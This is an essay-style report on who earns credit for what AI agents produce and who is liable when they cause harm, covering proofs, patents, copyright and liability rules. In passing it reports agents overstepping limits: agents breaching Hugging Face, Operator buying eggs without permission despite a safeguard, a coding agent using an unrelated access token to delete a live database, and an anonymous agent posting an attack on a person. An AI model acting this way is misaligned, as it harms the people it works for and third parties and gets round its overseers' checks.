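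Deposits and insurance both require a record of which agent belongs to whom. The European Parliament imagined a public register where anyone dealing with a robot could look up its fund and the limits on what the fund would pay. *Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three levels of registration for AI agents. The basic level gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard level records attributes such as the agent's function and who is responsible for deploying it, and gives the deployer some legal protection in return. Full registration adds a bond and an agreed way to settle disputes. Werbach hopes that insurers will use the records to price the risk, and that cheaper insurance will then encourage more registrations without a government mandate.

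Like any voluntary register, this one would miss operators who want to stay anonymous. Blycha and colleagues, who are promoting their own registry design, would have businesses turn away any agent without a valid registration, so that it could not get paid or rent computing power from them. The pressure to register would grow as more businesses joined. Copies would need registering too, since a $50,000 deposit that covers an agent and 49 unregistered copies amounts to $1,000 each. Even then, MJ Rathbun needed very little from any business that might have checked its registration. It had a computer, some access to models, and a blog. The model providers were the likeliest to be able to stop it, since they could have required a registered payer before answering its first request.

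## Who gets credit and ownership when an agent produces something valuable?

The employee who asked an agent to tidy the bookseller's database didn't plan for it to lose 400 orders or to discover that a courier was overcharging the firm by $60,000 a year. If the firm reprimanded the employee for the lost orders, the employee could ask for a bonus for the discovery, since both came from the same request. Most people would think there was at least a case for the reprimand but would find the request for a bonus somewhat presumptuous.

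### Why credit is harder to earn than blame

Sebastian Porsdam Mann, Brian Earp and colleagues defended this reaction in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (2023). They argued that people who use a language model can't take full credit for the good text it writes, but still deserve blame if their careless use of it does harm.

This seems fair because blame and credit require different things. People can deserve blame for doing nothing if they should have acted, but credit normally requires that the good result came from their own skill or effort. A lifeguard who sleeps while a swimmer drowns is to blame, but deserves no credit if the swimmer struggles ashore alone. The employee could perhaps have asked whether the database had a backup, but did nothing that would help catch a dishonest courier.

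In *Credit and Blame for AI-Generated Content* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues asked 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore to judge someone who had produced something helpful or harmful. The person had used an ordinary language model, a model trained on their own earlier work, or no AI. Participants generally gave more credit for a helpful result when the model was trained on the person's own work than when it was an ordinary one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame for harmful results, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people more when they had used either model than when they had used no AI.

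The result fits the idea that credit depends on skill, because a model trained on someone's writing reflects some of their past effort. But the participants judged pieces of content, not an agent's work over several days, and a survey can't show that the asymmetry is fair.

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm use the term "achievement gap", the counterpart of a responsibility gap, for cases where something good happens and nobody did enough to deserve praise for it. They judge an achievement by the value of the result, how much it was due to the person's actions rather than luck, how much effort or training it took, and whether the person acted voluntarily. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, with moves that surprised its programmers. The programmers deserve credit for building AlphaGo, but hardly any for those moves.

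Danaher and Nyholm are mainly worried about work, which gives many people their best chance to achieve something. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, replies that their thesis is ambiguous. It could mean that automation may open some achievement gaps, or that workers will end up with less achievement overall. The second claim is much stronger and needs evidence about what people do with the time that agents save them, but little of that evidence exists yet.

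The asymmetry between blame and credit has a limit, because if people can deserve blame for how they set up a run, they can also deserve credit for it. A manager who compares three agents, writes down what each may access and spends a week describing the warehouse deserves some praise for the savings, including those the manager never thought of. The asymmetry is greatest for people who did almost nothing, and long-horizon agents make such people common.

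### One sentence and a proof

Suppose someone with no mathematical training pastes a well-known open problem into an agent, goes to lunch, and comes back to a correct proof. This is now plausible. According to *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026), language models can produce a decent mathematical result within an hour with little or no human intervention.

The proof is valuable and the user acted voluntarily, but the user's effort was trivial. The agent would not have produced the proof without the request, just as nobody wins the lottery without buying a ticket. Unlike a lottery win, the proof may not have depended on luck, because the agent might solve the problem every time, but then it would have done so for anyone who asked.

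*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, which gives no credit for anything in a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a human did it by hand. Credit goes only to the indispensable human part, such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a new concept. Pasting a famous problem into an AI tool would earn no credit, while asking a good new question might earn a lot. The rule is hard on a mathematician who spends a year on a proof that next year's model can find quickly. It would be fairer to exclude only what the tools could do when the person did the work, though Guo's rule makes sense for a committee deciding whom to hire now.

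If the proof is wrong and the user announces it without having anyone check it, the user is to blame for misleading people. The user can deserve a good deal of blame for this even if they would have deserved almost no credit for a correct proof, because vouching for something unchecked is a mistake that takes no skill to make.

In most real cases, the human writes more than one sentence. Willison (2026) quotes a prompt that Anthropic's staff used while Claude was looking for weaknesses in cryptography: "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit". Refusing to accept an easy answer takes some judgement, though not much. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who on 20 November 2026 announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, did far more. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent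 checks* (2026) reports his account that he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. On that account, he has a real claim to credit and so, in some sense, does whoever or whatever made the suggestion.

### Who signs the mathematics

Mathematicians have had to settle such questions quickly. *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (Abrishami, 2026) reports that the share of new papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April to 25% in August, and that 6% of the August papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Some of the rise may come from people becoming more willing to admit using AI.

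People don't yet agree on whose name belongs on a proof that an AI found. OpenAI has put its company name on one, while the Leiden Declaration, a statement on AI by a group of mathematicians and other scholars, reserves credit for humans.

In May, OpenAI published a paper on a problem Paul Erdős posed about distances between points. A blogger named the staff who had prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that singling out the people "at the end of the funnel" was wrong, according to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). He had a point, because the people who trained the model contributed more to the proof than whoever typed the request.

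The Leiden Declaration (2026), published on 2 June and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, says that credit and responsibility belong to humans and "should not be given to automated systems", and that human authors alone are responsible for whether a result is correct. Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney signed the declaration but commented that allowing only human authors is already unrealistic.

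That summer OpenAI published ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, where it argued that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system would misrepresent how the result came about. Its staff had helped to prepare the manuscripts and the computer-checked versions, and the company took responsibility for their correctness. Generating the text needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000 at OpenAI's prices, so the search itself involved little human effort or expense for anyone to take credit for.

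*Quick clarification on authorship*, a Silicon Reckoner post by the mathematician Michael Harris, who helped write the declaration, quotes one of his co-authors calling OpenAI's position "extremely political". On this view, a company that takes all the responsibility and none of the credit is really promoting its product as a mathematician. That may well be so, but OpenAI's description of how it got the proofs could still be accurate. Harris also points out that the Association for Computing Machinery, a leading publisher in computer science, accepts only identifiable humans as authors, and each must have contributed to the work and take full responsibility for it. It does not allow collective authorship, so its journals would reject a paper signed by either OpenAI or an AI model.

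Publishers mostly justify such rules by saying that software can't take responsibility. Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, agrees, and says scientists who use these agents must oversee them carefully, disclose what they did, and answer questions about the work. This argument shows that a human must answer for a paper, but not that the same human deserves credit for the ideas. One of Harris's readers suggested listing the AI as a co-author while the humans take responsibility for everything, which would address the publishers' concern about responsibility but still break their rules.

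The dispute is partly about what an author is. In *AI ethicist Sven Nyholm discusses authorship, consciousness, and governing smart machines* (Miller, 2026), Nyholm says that the less people do, the weaker their claim to authorship, and that it makes little sense to call the AI the author instead. If so, some texts will have no author. *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship* (Bjerre, 2026) instead defines the author as whoever can answer for a text, even if they are not its only source. By that definition, OpenAI became the author of the ten proofs when it took responsibility for them, although it said that humans had not written the arguments.

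For centuries the person who found a proof also took responsibility for it, so a paper could show both with one name. Now an agent can find a proof that a person takes responsibility for. Papers would be clearer if they printed one statement about how the result was produced and another naming the people responsible for it. Film credits make a similar distinction, listing hundreds of people by role.

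It is difficult even to name someone who can answer for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of code, without a paper to explain them. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics objected that no human could reasonably claim to be responsible for such a document, or even to understand it. The association also doubted that any mathematician could be fully certain of the proof. That complaint is weaker, because software has checked every step and two organisations that maintain the checking tools endorsed the result the next day. The complaint about understanding is harder to answer. Bjerre's example of people keeping authority over AI is a trial in which a second opinion from AI raised the accuracy of 70 clinicians' diagnoses from 75% to 82%. That example doesn't fit this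 proof, because a doctor can judge a second opinion but nobody can read 17 million lines of code.

The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, and the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls it the most classical and compelling of them. But the institute is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). People who explain an AI's proof therefore have a good claim to some of the credit, since they help other mathematicians understand it.

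The institute can also share an award with earlier researchers if a solution depends crucially on their insights. In September, theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on the social network Mastodon, quoted this rule and imagined the prize for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, going to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Their research programme had led to the result, and the institute can't give a prize to an AI. Paying them would recognise people whose contribution took skill and who are easily overlooked in an announcement about AI. A similar worry about credit arose when undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology planned a contest to solve open problems with AI. Several thousand people signed a letter warning that AI companies would take credit for the students' efforts, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports.

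Some mathematicians want to worry less about credit. András Juhász of Oxford argues in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that mathematicians should aim to enlarge public mathematical knowledge, whether humans or AI make the discoveries. That is a good reason not to keep problems unsolved for the sake of people's careers. But universities still have to decide whom to hire. Etingof and Gerovitch, who want mathematicians to give up their "ownership culture", would judge candidates more by talks, discussion and oral examination. These take longer than counting papers, but an agent can't do them for the candidate.

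### Patents and copyright

Nobody can own a theorem, so mathematicians argue mostly about reputation. Inventions, text and code also raise the legal question of whether anyone has the right to stop others from using them.

The American computer scientist Stephen Thaler has spent years testing whether an AI can be credited as an inventor. He applied for patents on a drinks container and a flashing light, and named his program DABUS as the only inventor. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court held that American patent law requires a human inventor, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. The appeals court did not decide whether people can patent what they invent with an AI's help.

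In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office said that an invention made with AI could be patented only if a human had made a "significant" contribution, a test that courts use to decide who counts as a joint inventor. It withdrew that guidance in November 2025 because the test was meant for dividing an invention among humans, and it treated AI as a tool like laboratory equipment. An applicant must now show, as for any other invention, that a human conceived it, which means having a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. A user who only asks an agent for a better drinks container doesn't have such an idea. If the agent then designs one by itself, the container has no inventor and nobody can patent it.

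The patent office normally accepts an applicant's word about who the inventor is, so an applicant could probably leave out the agent's role without being questioned. But if the applicant later sues a competitor for copying the container, the competitor's lawyers could obtain the interaction log and use it to challenge the patent.

Copyright law is similar. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), another appeals court held that a picture Thaler attributed solely to a machine could not be copyrighted, because copyright requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case too, in March 2026. The US Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone don't give a person enough control over the result to make them its author, at least with the technology then available. People can still claim copyright in the parts they wrote and in the way they changed or arranged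 the machine's output.

Under American copyright law, effort doesn't make up for a lack of control. Jason Allen said he had used at least 624 prompts to make a picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair, but the US Copyright Office refused to register it unless he disclaimed the parts the AI had generated. This standard is harsher than Danaher and Nyholm's account, in which demanding effort counts towards an achievement. Effort alone has not been enough for copyright since 1991, when the Supreme Court refused to protect an alphabetical list of names and telephone numbers.

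| What the person did | US patent | US copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a result in one sentence | None, if the agent conceived the invention | None in what the agent produced |
| Worked out the solution and had the agent build it | Possible | Only in whatever the person wrote |
| Substantially reworked the agent's output | Possible, if the person conceived what the patent claims | In the person's own changes and arrangement |

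By contrast, when a work has no human author, Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for it as the author and protects the work for 50 years. A person who starts an agent might therefore own what it writes without deserving any credit for it. The rule predates today's AI agents, courts have rarely applied it, and the government has consulted on abolishing it.

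### Who keeps the money

People often own things they deserve no credit for, such as a house they inherited. If an agent trades shares in its operator's account and makes $100,000, the money belongs to the operator because the account is the operator's. With human agents, the law of agency already goes further and can let a principal keep money earned in a way the principal would never have approved. In *Reading v Attorney-General* (1951), a British army sergeant in Cairo had earned about £20,000 by riding in uniform on smugglers' lorries so that the police would not search them. The House of Lords let the Crown keep the money, although the Crown had done nothing to earn it. Similarly, when an employee sets an AI agent running at work, the employer will usually own the results.

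Owning an agent does not always mean owning what it produces. Stephen Thaler told the UK Supreme Court that he owned the inventions of his AI system, DABUS, because he owned DABUS, much as a farmer who owns a cow also owns her calf. In 2023 the court rejected the comparison because the rule about calves applies to physical things, not ideas.

Contracts fill some of the gap. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 gave users whatever rights the company had in the output, "if any". The qualifier matters because a company can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist. If an agent writes a trading program by itself, the contract stops OpenAI from claiming it but may not stop a competitor who obtains a copy honestly from using it. In America, the user's best protection is to keep the code secret. A developer could instead write a contract that claims a tenth of its customers' trading profits,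 and the only constraint is that customers might leave.

### Should whoever takes the gain also bear the loss?

The Roman jurist Paul wrote that it is natural for the benefits of a thing to go to whoever bears its disadvantages. People now more often argue the reverse, that whoever takes the benefits should bear the losses. Another of Harris's readers applies this to AI companies, arguing that they should accept liability for the bad effects of their software if they want credit for the good ones.

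The argument appeals to fairness, since it seems wrong for an operator to keep the profits from a hundred successful runs and leave a stranger with the loss from the next. Nobody has to prove carelessness, and it is often easier to find out who was paid than who was at fault. The argument also explains why the bookseller should keep the $60,000 it recovers from the courier. The bookseller has to replace the lost books, and would have had to even if the agent had discovered nothing.

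The rule must make the operator bear the whole loss, not just give up its profit. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of making its operator $100,000 and a 10% chance of making nothing and costing strangers $2 million. On average, the operator gains $90,000 and the strangers lose $200,000. If the operator has to give up only its profit from a failed run, which is zero, it will start the agent. If it must pay the $2 million, it expects to lose $110,000 and won't.

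However, it is a poor rule for dividing the cost among companies. If the developer of this agent earned a $200 subscription fee from a deployment that made the operator $100,000, a split in proportion to their gains would charge the developer about $4,000 of a $2 million loss. That would be absurd if the developer had known about the fault for months. Gains can also be hard to measure. A company that gives an agent away may want publicity or data, and a volunteer who repairs scientific software may gain nothing. The argument is more useful for choosing someone to pay the victim promptly than for deciding how much that person can recover from everyone else.

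Companies already apply a version of the rule in their contracts with customers. OpenAI's consumer terms let the user own the output and limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or the previous year's fees. The user therefore took most of the gain and most of the risk. But someone else harmed by the agent never agreed to that limit and can sue the developer for the full amount.

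## What would each rule decide in the same cases?

A stranger who can sue a developer for the full amount may still lose, depending on whom the law holds responsible. The proposals so far come down to five main rules. Under negligence, whoever was careless pays, and nobody can avoid liability by saying that the agent acted autonomously. California law already works this way. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson also refuses to treat agents as independent actors.

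Under the employer rule, the operator is liable for an agent's wrongs as it would be for an employee's. Under the developer rule, the developer pays even if it was careful. An autonomy scale moves liability from the user to the developer as agents become more independent. Under the insurance rule, the agent's own insurer pays the victim first, then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

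### The autonomy scale

The scale comes from *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief that the European think tank Interface produced with the Ada Lovelace Institute. It borrows from Britain's Automated Vehicles Act and an earlier Act from 2018. Under the 2018 Act, a self-driving car's insurer compensates victims and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

Interface would rate agents from 1 to 5 by how broad their tasks are, who decides when and how they act, and how freely they can use outside tools and websites.

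| Level | What the agent does | Who is mostly liable | Liability without fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A few narrow tasks under close supervision | The user | No |
| 3 | Wider tasks, with the user still in charge | The user, or a mixture | No |
| 4 | Broad, open-ended goals, perhaps with checks such as sign-off for payments | The developer | Perhaps, if the checks are weak |
| 5 | Almost anything, with open access and very little human involvement | The developer | Perhaps |

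"Developer" here includes the integrator. Interface would often make the two jointly liable so that the victim doesn't have to work out which of them made the mistake. The entry for level 3 is vague because the brief is inconsistent. In its summary, responsibility starts to move away from the user at level 3, but in its main text the user is still responsible at that level. The user keeps some liability at every level.

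### The four cases under the five rules

No court has decided any of the four cases, so every outcome in this table is an inference. The table leaves out contract claims, such as the customer's claim against the distributor.

| Rule | Hugging Face breach (inferred) | Davos sponsorship (inferred) | Attack on Shambaugh (inferred) | Spoiled medicines (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | OpenAI, if restarting the tests was careless | The integrator at most, because the loss is purely financial | The operator, if anyone can find them | The integrator, and probably the distributor |
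| Employer rule | OpenAI | Heyneman, if the businessman had good reason to rely on the agent | The operator, if anyone can find them | The distributor |
| Developer rule | OpenAI | The developer, if the law covers financial loss | The company whose model wrote the post, if the law covers reputation | The developer |
| Autonomy scale | OpenAI | Mostly the developer and integrator | Mostly the developer and integrator | The distributor at level 3; mostly the developer and integrator at level 4 |
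| Insurance rule | OpenAI's insurer | The insurer, if the policy covers unauthorised promises | Nobody, unless the operator bought cover | The insurer, up to the policy's limit |

The rules agree on who is responsible for the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI trained the model, built the agents and ran them. They differ mainly in what Hugging Face would have to prove. In negligence, it would have to show that somebody at OpenAI was careless, while under the employer rule it would only have to show that the agents broke in while doing OpenAI's work. *They can book trips and manage work projects* (Chesterman, 2026) argues that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that harder questions arise when delegation becomes loss of control. Those questions may be harder for regulators, but it is easier to decide who pays for the breach than in the other three cases.

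The medicine case is much harder, because almost every rule would make a different party pay the $1 million. The autonomy scale doesn't give a definite answer. The agent had a broad goal and 90 days to pursue it, which suggests level 4. But it worked inside one company's systems, and a reviewer could have stopped it on any day, so the developer would argue for level 3. Who bears most of the loss therefore depends on a difference of one level, and there is no agreed way to measure autonomy. Interface accepts that this is an open research problem.

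In the Davos case, the rules disagree partly because there are two possible victims. The employer rule could protect the businessman at Heyneman's expense, while the developer rule could compensate either of them. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes a more detailed split based on who could best prevent, monitor or control each risk. The company providing the agent would be responsible for anything the agent did beyond its instructions, and the account holder would be responsible for giving fraudulent instructions or knowingly overriding a required warning. Under that split, the provider would be responsible for the sponsorship unless Heyneman had knowingly overridden a required warning about payments.

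If Heyneman sued in negligence in the United States, the result might depend on the state. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts twelve states where a claimant's carelessness only reduces the award. In four states and the District of Columbia, a claimant who was even 1% at fault gets nothing. In most other states, a claimant gets nothing once their share of the fault reaches about half. So a user whom the jury considers half to blame could recover half the loss in California and nothing in Virginia. Haykel worries that developers will often manage to put half the blame on the user.

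The rules disagree about Shambaugh's case too, but his more basic problem is that nobody knows who the operator is. Negligence and the employer rule give him a good claim against a person he can't find. The developer rule gives him a company to sue, though he would first have to learn which of several companies' models wrote the post.

### Five tests

A good rule should get money to the victim, preferably from someone who could have prevented the harm. Courts have to be able to apply it with the records they have. It shouldn't discourage useful work or reward people for ignoring what their agents do.

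| Rule | Does the victim get the money? | Could the payer have prevented the harm? | Are the records good enough? | Does it reward looking away? | Does it deter useful work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Only with proof that someone was careless | Yes | Partly; much of the evidence is inside companies | Not if courts treat looking away as careless | Least of the five |
| Employer rule | Yes, if the operator is known and solvent | Partly, by setting limits and checking | Usually, if the victim can link the agent to its operator | No | Yes, for hobbyists and volunteers |
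| Developer rule | Usually | Partly, by training the model better | Usually, if the victim can identify the model | Yes, for operators | Yes, for developers of free models |
| Autonomy scale | Usually | Yes, if the court picks the right level | No | Yes | Somewhat |
| Insurance rule | Quickly, if there is a policy | Only by meeting the insurer's conditions | Not yet; insurers have little data | Yes, unless the price depends on supervision | Yes, if cover is expensive |

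A negligence rule can leave small losses uncompensated. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* logged Operator, an early OpenAI agent, into his grocery account. Haykel recounts that it spent $31.43 on eggs without his permission, even though OpenAI had built in safeguards to make it ask before buying anything. A court might well decide that OpenAI had taken reasonable care, and Fowler would then bear the loss. Even if OpenAI had been careless, nobody would hire an expert to prove it over $31. A company could make the same small mistake with many customers and face few claims, unless they sued as a group.

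Larger negligence claims are difficult because there are few accepted standards for building agents. Pan, Swaroop and colleagues, in *Position*, think existing technical research could help by showing which harms are foreseeable and what a developer could reasonably do about them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that developers will argue that agents' usefulness outweighs even large risks. That argument shouldn't help them much under Learned Hand's test, because asking for confirmation before a purchase would barely reduce an agent's usefulness.

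The employer rule fails when the operator is the victim. In April 2026, a coding agent had trouble with its login details while working in a test environment at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to Brinsa, the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. Under the employer rule, PocketOS would have to bear the loss itself. That may be fair because PocketOS chose the agent, but it is hard to judge without knowing whether the agent's makers had warned of such behaviour.

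The rule may also discourage some useful work. Xu objects that people who bear full liability for an agent will keep tight control over it and limit what it can do. That is a drawback for a volunteer repairing scientific software, but such caution seems to be what the rule should produce for a warehouse full of medicine.

The insurance rule is unlikely to help in the MJ Rathbun case, because an operator who hides from model providers probably won't buy a policy. Haykel describes a possible remedy, a fund that pays victims without proof of fault. The American fund for oil spills compensates victims when the polluter can't or won't pay, then pursues the polluter for the money. A similar fund could pay Shambaugh even if the operator remained anonymous. But if joining is voluntary, the safest developers may stay out to avoid subsidising the rest, and the fund would then have to charge more or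 pay less.

Insurance also needs another rule to settle who finally bears the loss. If the distributor bought the policy in the medicine case, its insurer could try to recover from the integrator and the developer. An insurer normally can't sue its own customer, so it could only raise the distributor's premium. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that insurers can influence safety only as far as the law makes their customers liable. It argues that liability without fault generally suits insurance better, because it leaves policyholders less room to argue that they shouldn't have to pay.

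To set a sensible price, insurers need to use records of what an agent did to estimate what it might cost. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to do this by combining the agent's observed behaviour with the setting it works in and what its customers stand to lose. Some companies are buying insurance without waiting for better data. Doctronic, which is testing AI-assisted prescription renewals in Utah, has bought malpractice insurance, and Tanner quotes Brian Anderson's view that this may be a sign that technology companies are accepting a share of the liability.

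### The reward for looking away

If less control means less liability, an operator can gain by giving up control. Suppose the distributor can pay $30,000 for a proper review of the agent's work, which would cut the chance of a $1 million loss from 5% to 1%. The review saves $40,000 on average, which is more than it costs. Now suppose courts make the distributor bear 80% of any loss if it reviews the work, because it was in control, but only 20% if it doesn't.

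| | With review | Without review |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the review | $30,000 | $0 |
| Average loss | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Distributor's share of the loss | $8,000 | $10,000 |
| Distributor's total cost | $38,000 | $10,000 |
| Everyone's total cost | $40,000 | $50,000 |

The distributor saves $28,000 by cancelling the review, but everyone together ends up $10,000 worse off. The developer's expected bill rises from $2,000 to $40,000, and the developer may not know that the review has been cancelled.

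Interface warns that users might carelessly deploy very autonomous agents because they believe they will be "off the hook". It proposes that users should still have a duty to take care in choosing an agent and deciding to deploy it.

In the example, a court would then ask whether it was reasonable to run the agent without a review. It wasn't, because a $30,000 review would have saved $40,000. If the court therefore makes the distributor pay the whole loss, the distributor's average cost is $50,000 without a review and $38,000 with one, so it will review. If the review had cost $60,000, skipping it would have been reasonable, and the distributor would still owe only 20% of the loss. People could therefore still run agents unsupervised when supervision would cost more than it saves.

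Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give this approach a philosophical basis. They imagine the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of messages an hour and sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. They ask whether the instructions she set beforehand protected what her job required her to protect, including confidentiality, and whether she inspected the results and revised the instructions. Asking whether she controlled that particular message would always give her an excuse, because she gave up control of individual messages when she delegated them. If nobody can properly oversee an agent in a particular job, she shouldn't deploy it there yet.

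They argue that she is answerable even if she was not at fault, because she could have taken precautions earlier. That is a persuasive reason for her to owe people an explanation, but it is less clear that she should also have to pay. Asking whether her instructions were adequate also reintroduces a question much like whether she was at fault.

Courts would also have to distinguish operators who chose not to look from those who couldn't. Mukherjee and Chang argue that if a developer's design hides sub-agents from the user, the user's failure to step in doesn't excuse the developer, because the design made that failure foreseeable.

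Another answer is to keep the operator's liability the same however closely it supervises the agent, as the employer rule does. The distributor would pay the whole loss either way, so its total cost would be $40,000 with the review and $50,000 without it. It would choose the review, and no court would have to decide how carefully anyone had supervised the agent.

But this works only if the fixed share is large, above 75% with these figures. If the operator always paid half, reviewing would cost it $35,000 and skipping the review $25,000, so it would still cancel the review. Under the developer rule, the operator's share also doesn't depend on how closely it was watching, but that share is zero, so the operator has no reason to pay for a review.

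Lawmakers who prefer the autonomy scale could rate an agent by the controls it offers instead of the controls people use. An operator could then no longer reduce its liability by ignoring the controls, but developers would have a reason to add controls that nobody can use. Suppose an integrator gives a level 5 agent an approval button that appears every 22 seconds. A person now formally approves every step, so the agent might drop to level 3 and most of the liability would return to the user, who has gained no real control.

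This seems to me the most damaging counter-example to the scale.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns against turning human overseers into "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for outcomes they had little control over. A court could disregard impractical controls, as the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would, but it would then have to judge how people actually use the agent, not just look up its level on a chart.

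### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. The developer can't monitor these copies, update them or switch them off, and other people can remove their safeguards. These models are the main counter-example to the developer rule. If a stranger downloads one, trains it not to refuse anything and sets it to attack a hospital, the rule would make the developer pay for an attack it could no longer stop.

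The developer would also have trouble defending itself. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that a developer who blames a user for bypassing the safeguards would have to prove who the user was and what they did, and possibly that the safeguards were good enough. A company that runs the model on its own servers may have logs of who used it and how, but a developer has none when the model runs on a stranger's computer.

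*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes an approach that three Harvard researchers based on medieval English law about animals. The researchers sort AI systems by how dangerous the systems are and whether anyone can answer for them. A city's advice chatbot counts as a Pomeranian and a system that ranks emergency patients counts as a pit bull, and both have owners who are responsible for them. Low-risk open models count as foxes, which the law mostly tolerates. Their developers would be liable only for deliberately sharing a malicious model or for extreme carelessness. Dangerous systems that nobody controls count as wolves.

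The copy of a downloaded model that does the damage runs on a computer that somebody owns or rents, so the model isn't really ownerless. The employer rule would make whoever runs that copy pay for the damage. This works well when a company downloads a model to manage its warehouse, but badly when the operator hides. If MJ Rathbun had run entirely on downloaded models, no provider could have cut it off.

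A rule that judges the decision to delegate would naturally judge developers on the decision to publish. That is the last moment at which a developer has full control, and it can test what the model is able to do beforehand. A developer should need much better reasons to publish a model that can break into servers than to publish one for summarising articles. The European directive has a simpler rule, which exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects volunteers, but a company that builds the software into a product it sells can still be liable.

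### Immunity in exchange for audits

A safe harbour offers developers protection from lawsuits if they take specified precautions. Haykel discusses two proposals from 2025. California's SB 813, as it stood that May, would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to audit developers. A developer that passed would have a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from claims over mistakes their AI makes when licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use it. In return, developers would have to publish details of the AI's training data, limits and known failures.

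This rule would give developers less reason to hide problems, and auditors might find a fault before it harmed anyone. But auditors who depend on developers for their income may compete by being lenient. An audit can also go out of date within weeks, and the attorney general may lack the expertise to notice. Haykel again cites the egg case, in which Operator got past its own safeguards even though OpenAI had cleared it for a limited release, so even a competent audit may not justify immunity.

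Haykel suggests that narrower protection might work better. A law could limit the protection to certain uses, as the RISE Act does, or cap the damages a certified developer owes. A cap still gives the developer some reason to prevent harm but, like a deposit that limits the victim's claim, it can leave victims without full compensation. The law could also protect the developer only against claims from people who chose to use the agent. Heyneman and the distributor would then lose their claims, while Shambaugh and the customer whose medicines spoiled would keep theirs. This third option seems the fairest, since people who choose an agent can at least read the audit first.

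The RISE Act would leave professionals fully answerable for their decisions. Bettelheim and Owens report that the American Medical Association is instead asking for laws that protect physicians who use AI tools as intended and require AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. If Congress gave both doctors and developers immunity, a patient injured by an AI tool's mistake might have a claim only if a hospital had required the doctor to use the tool.
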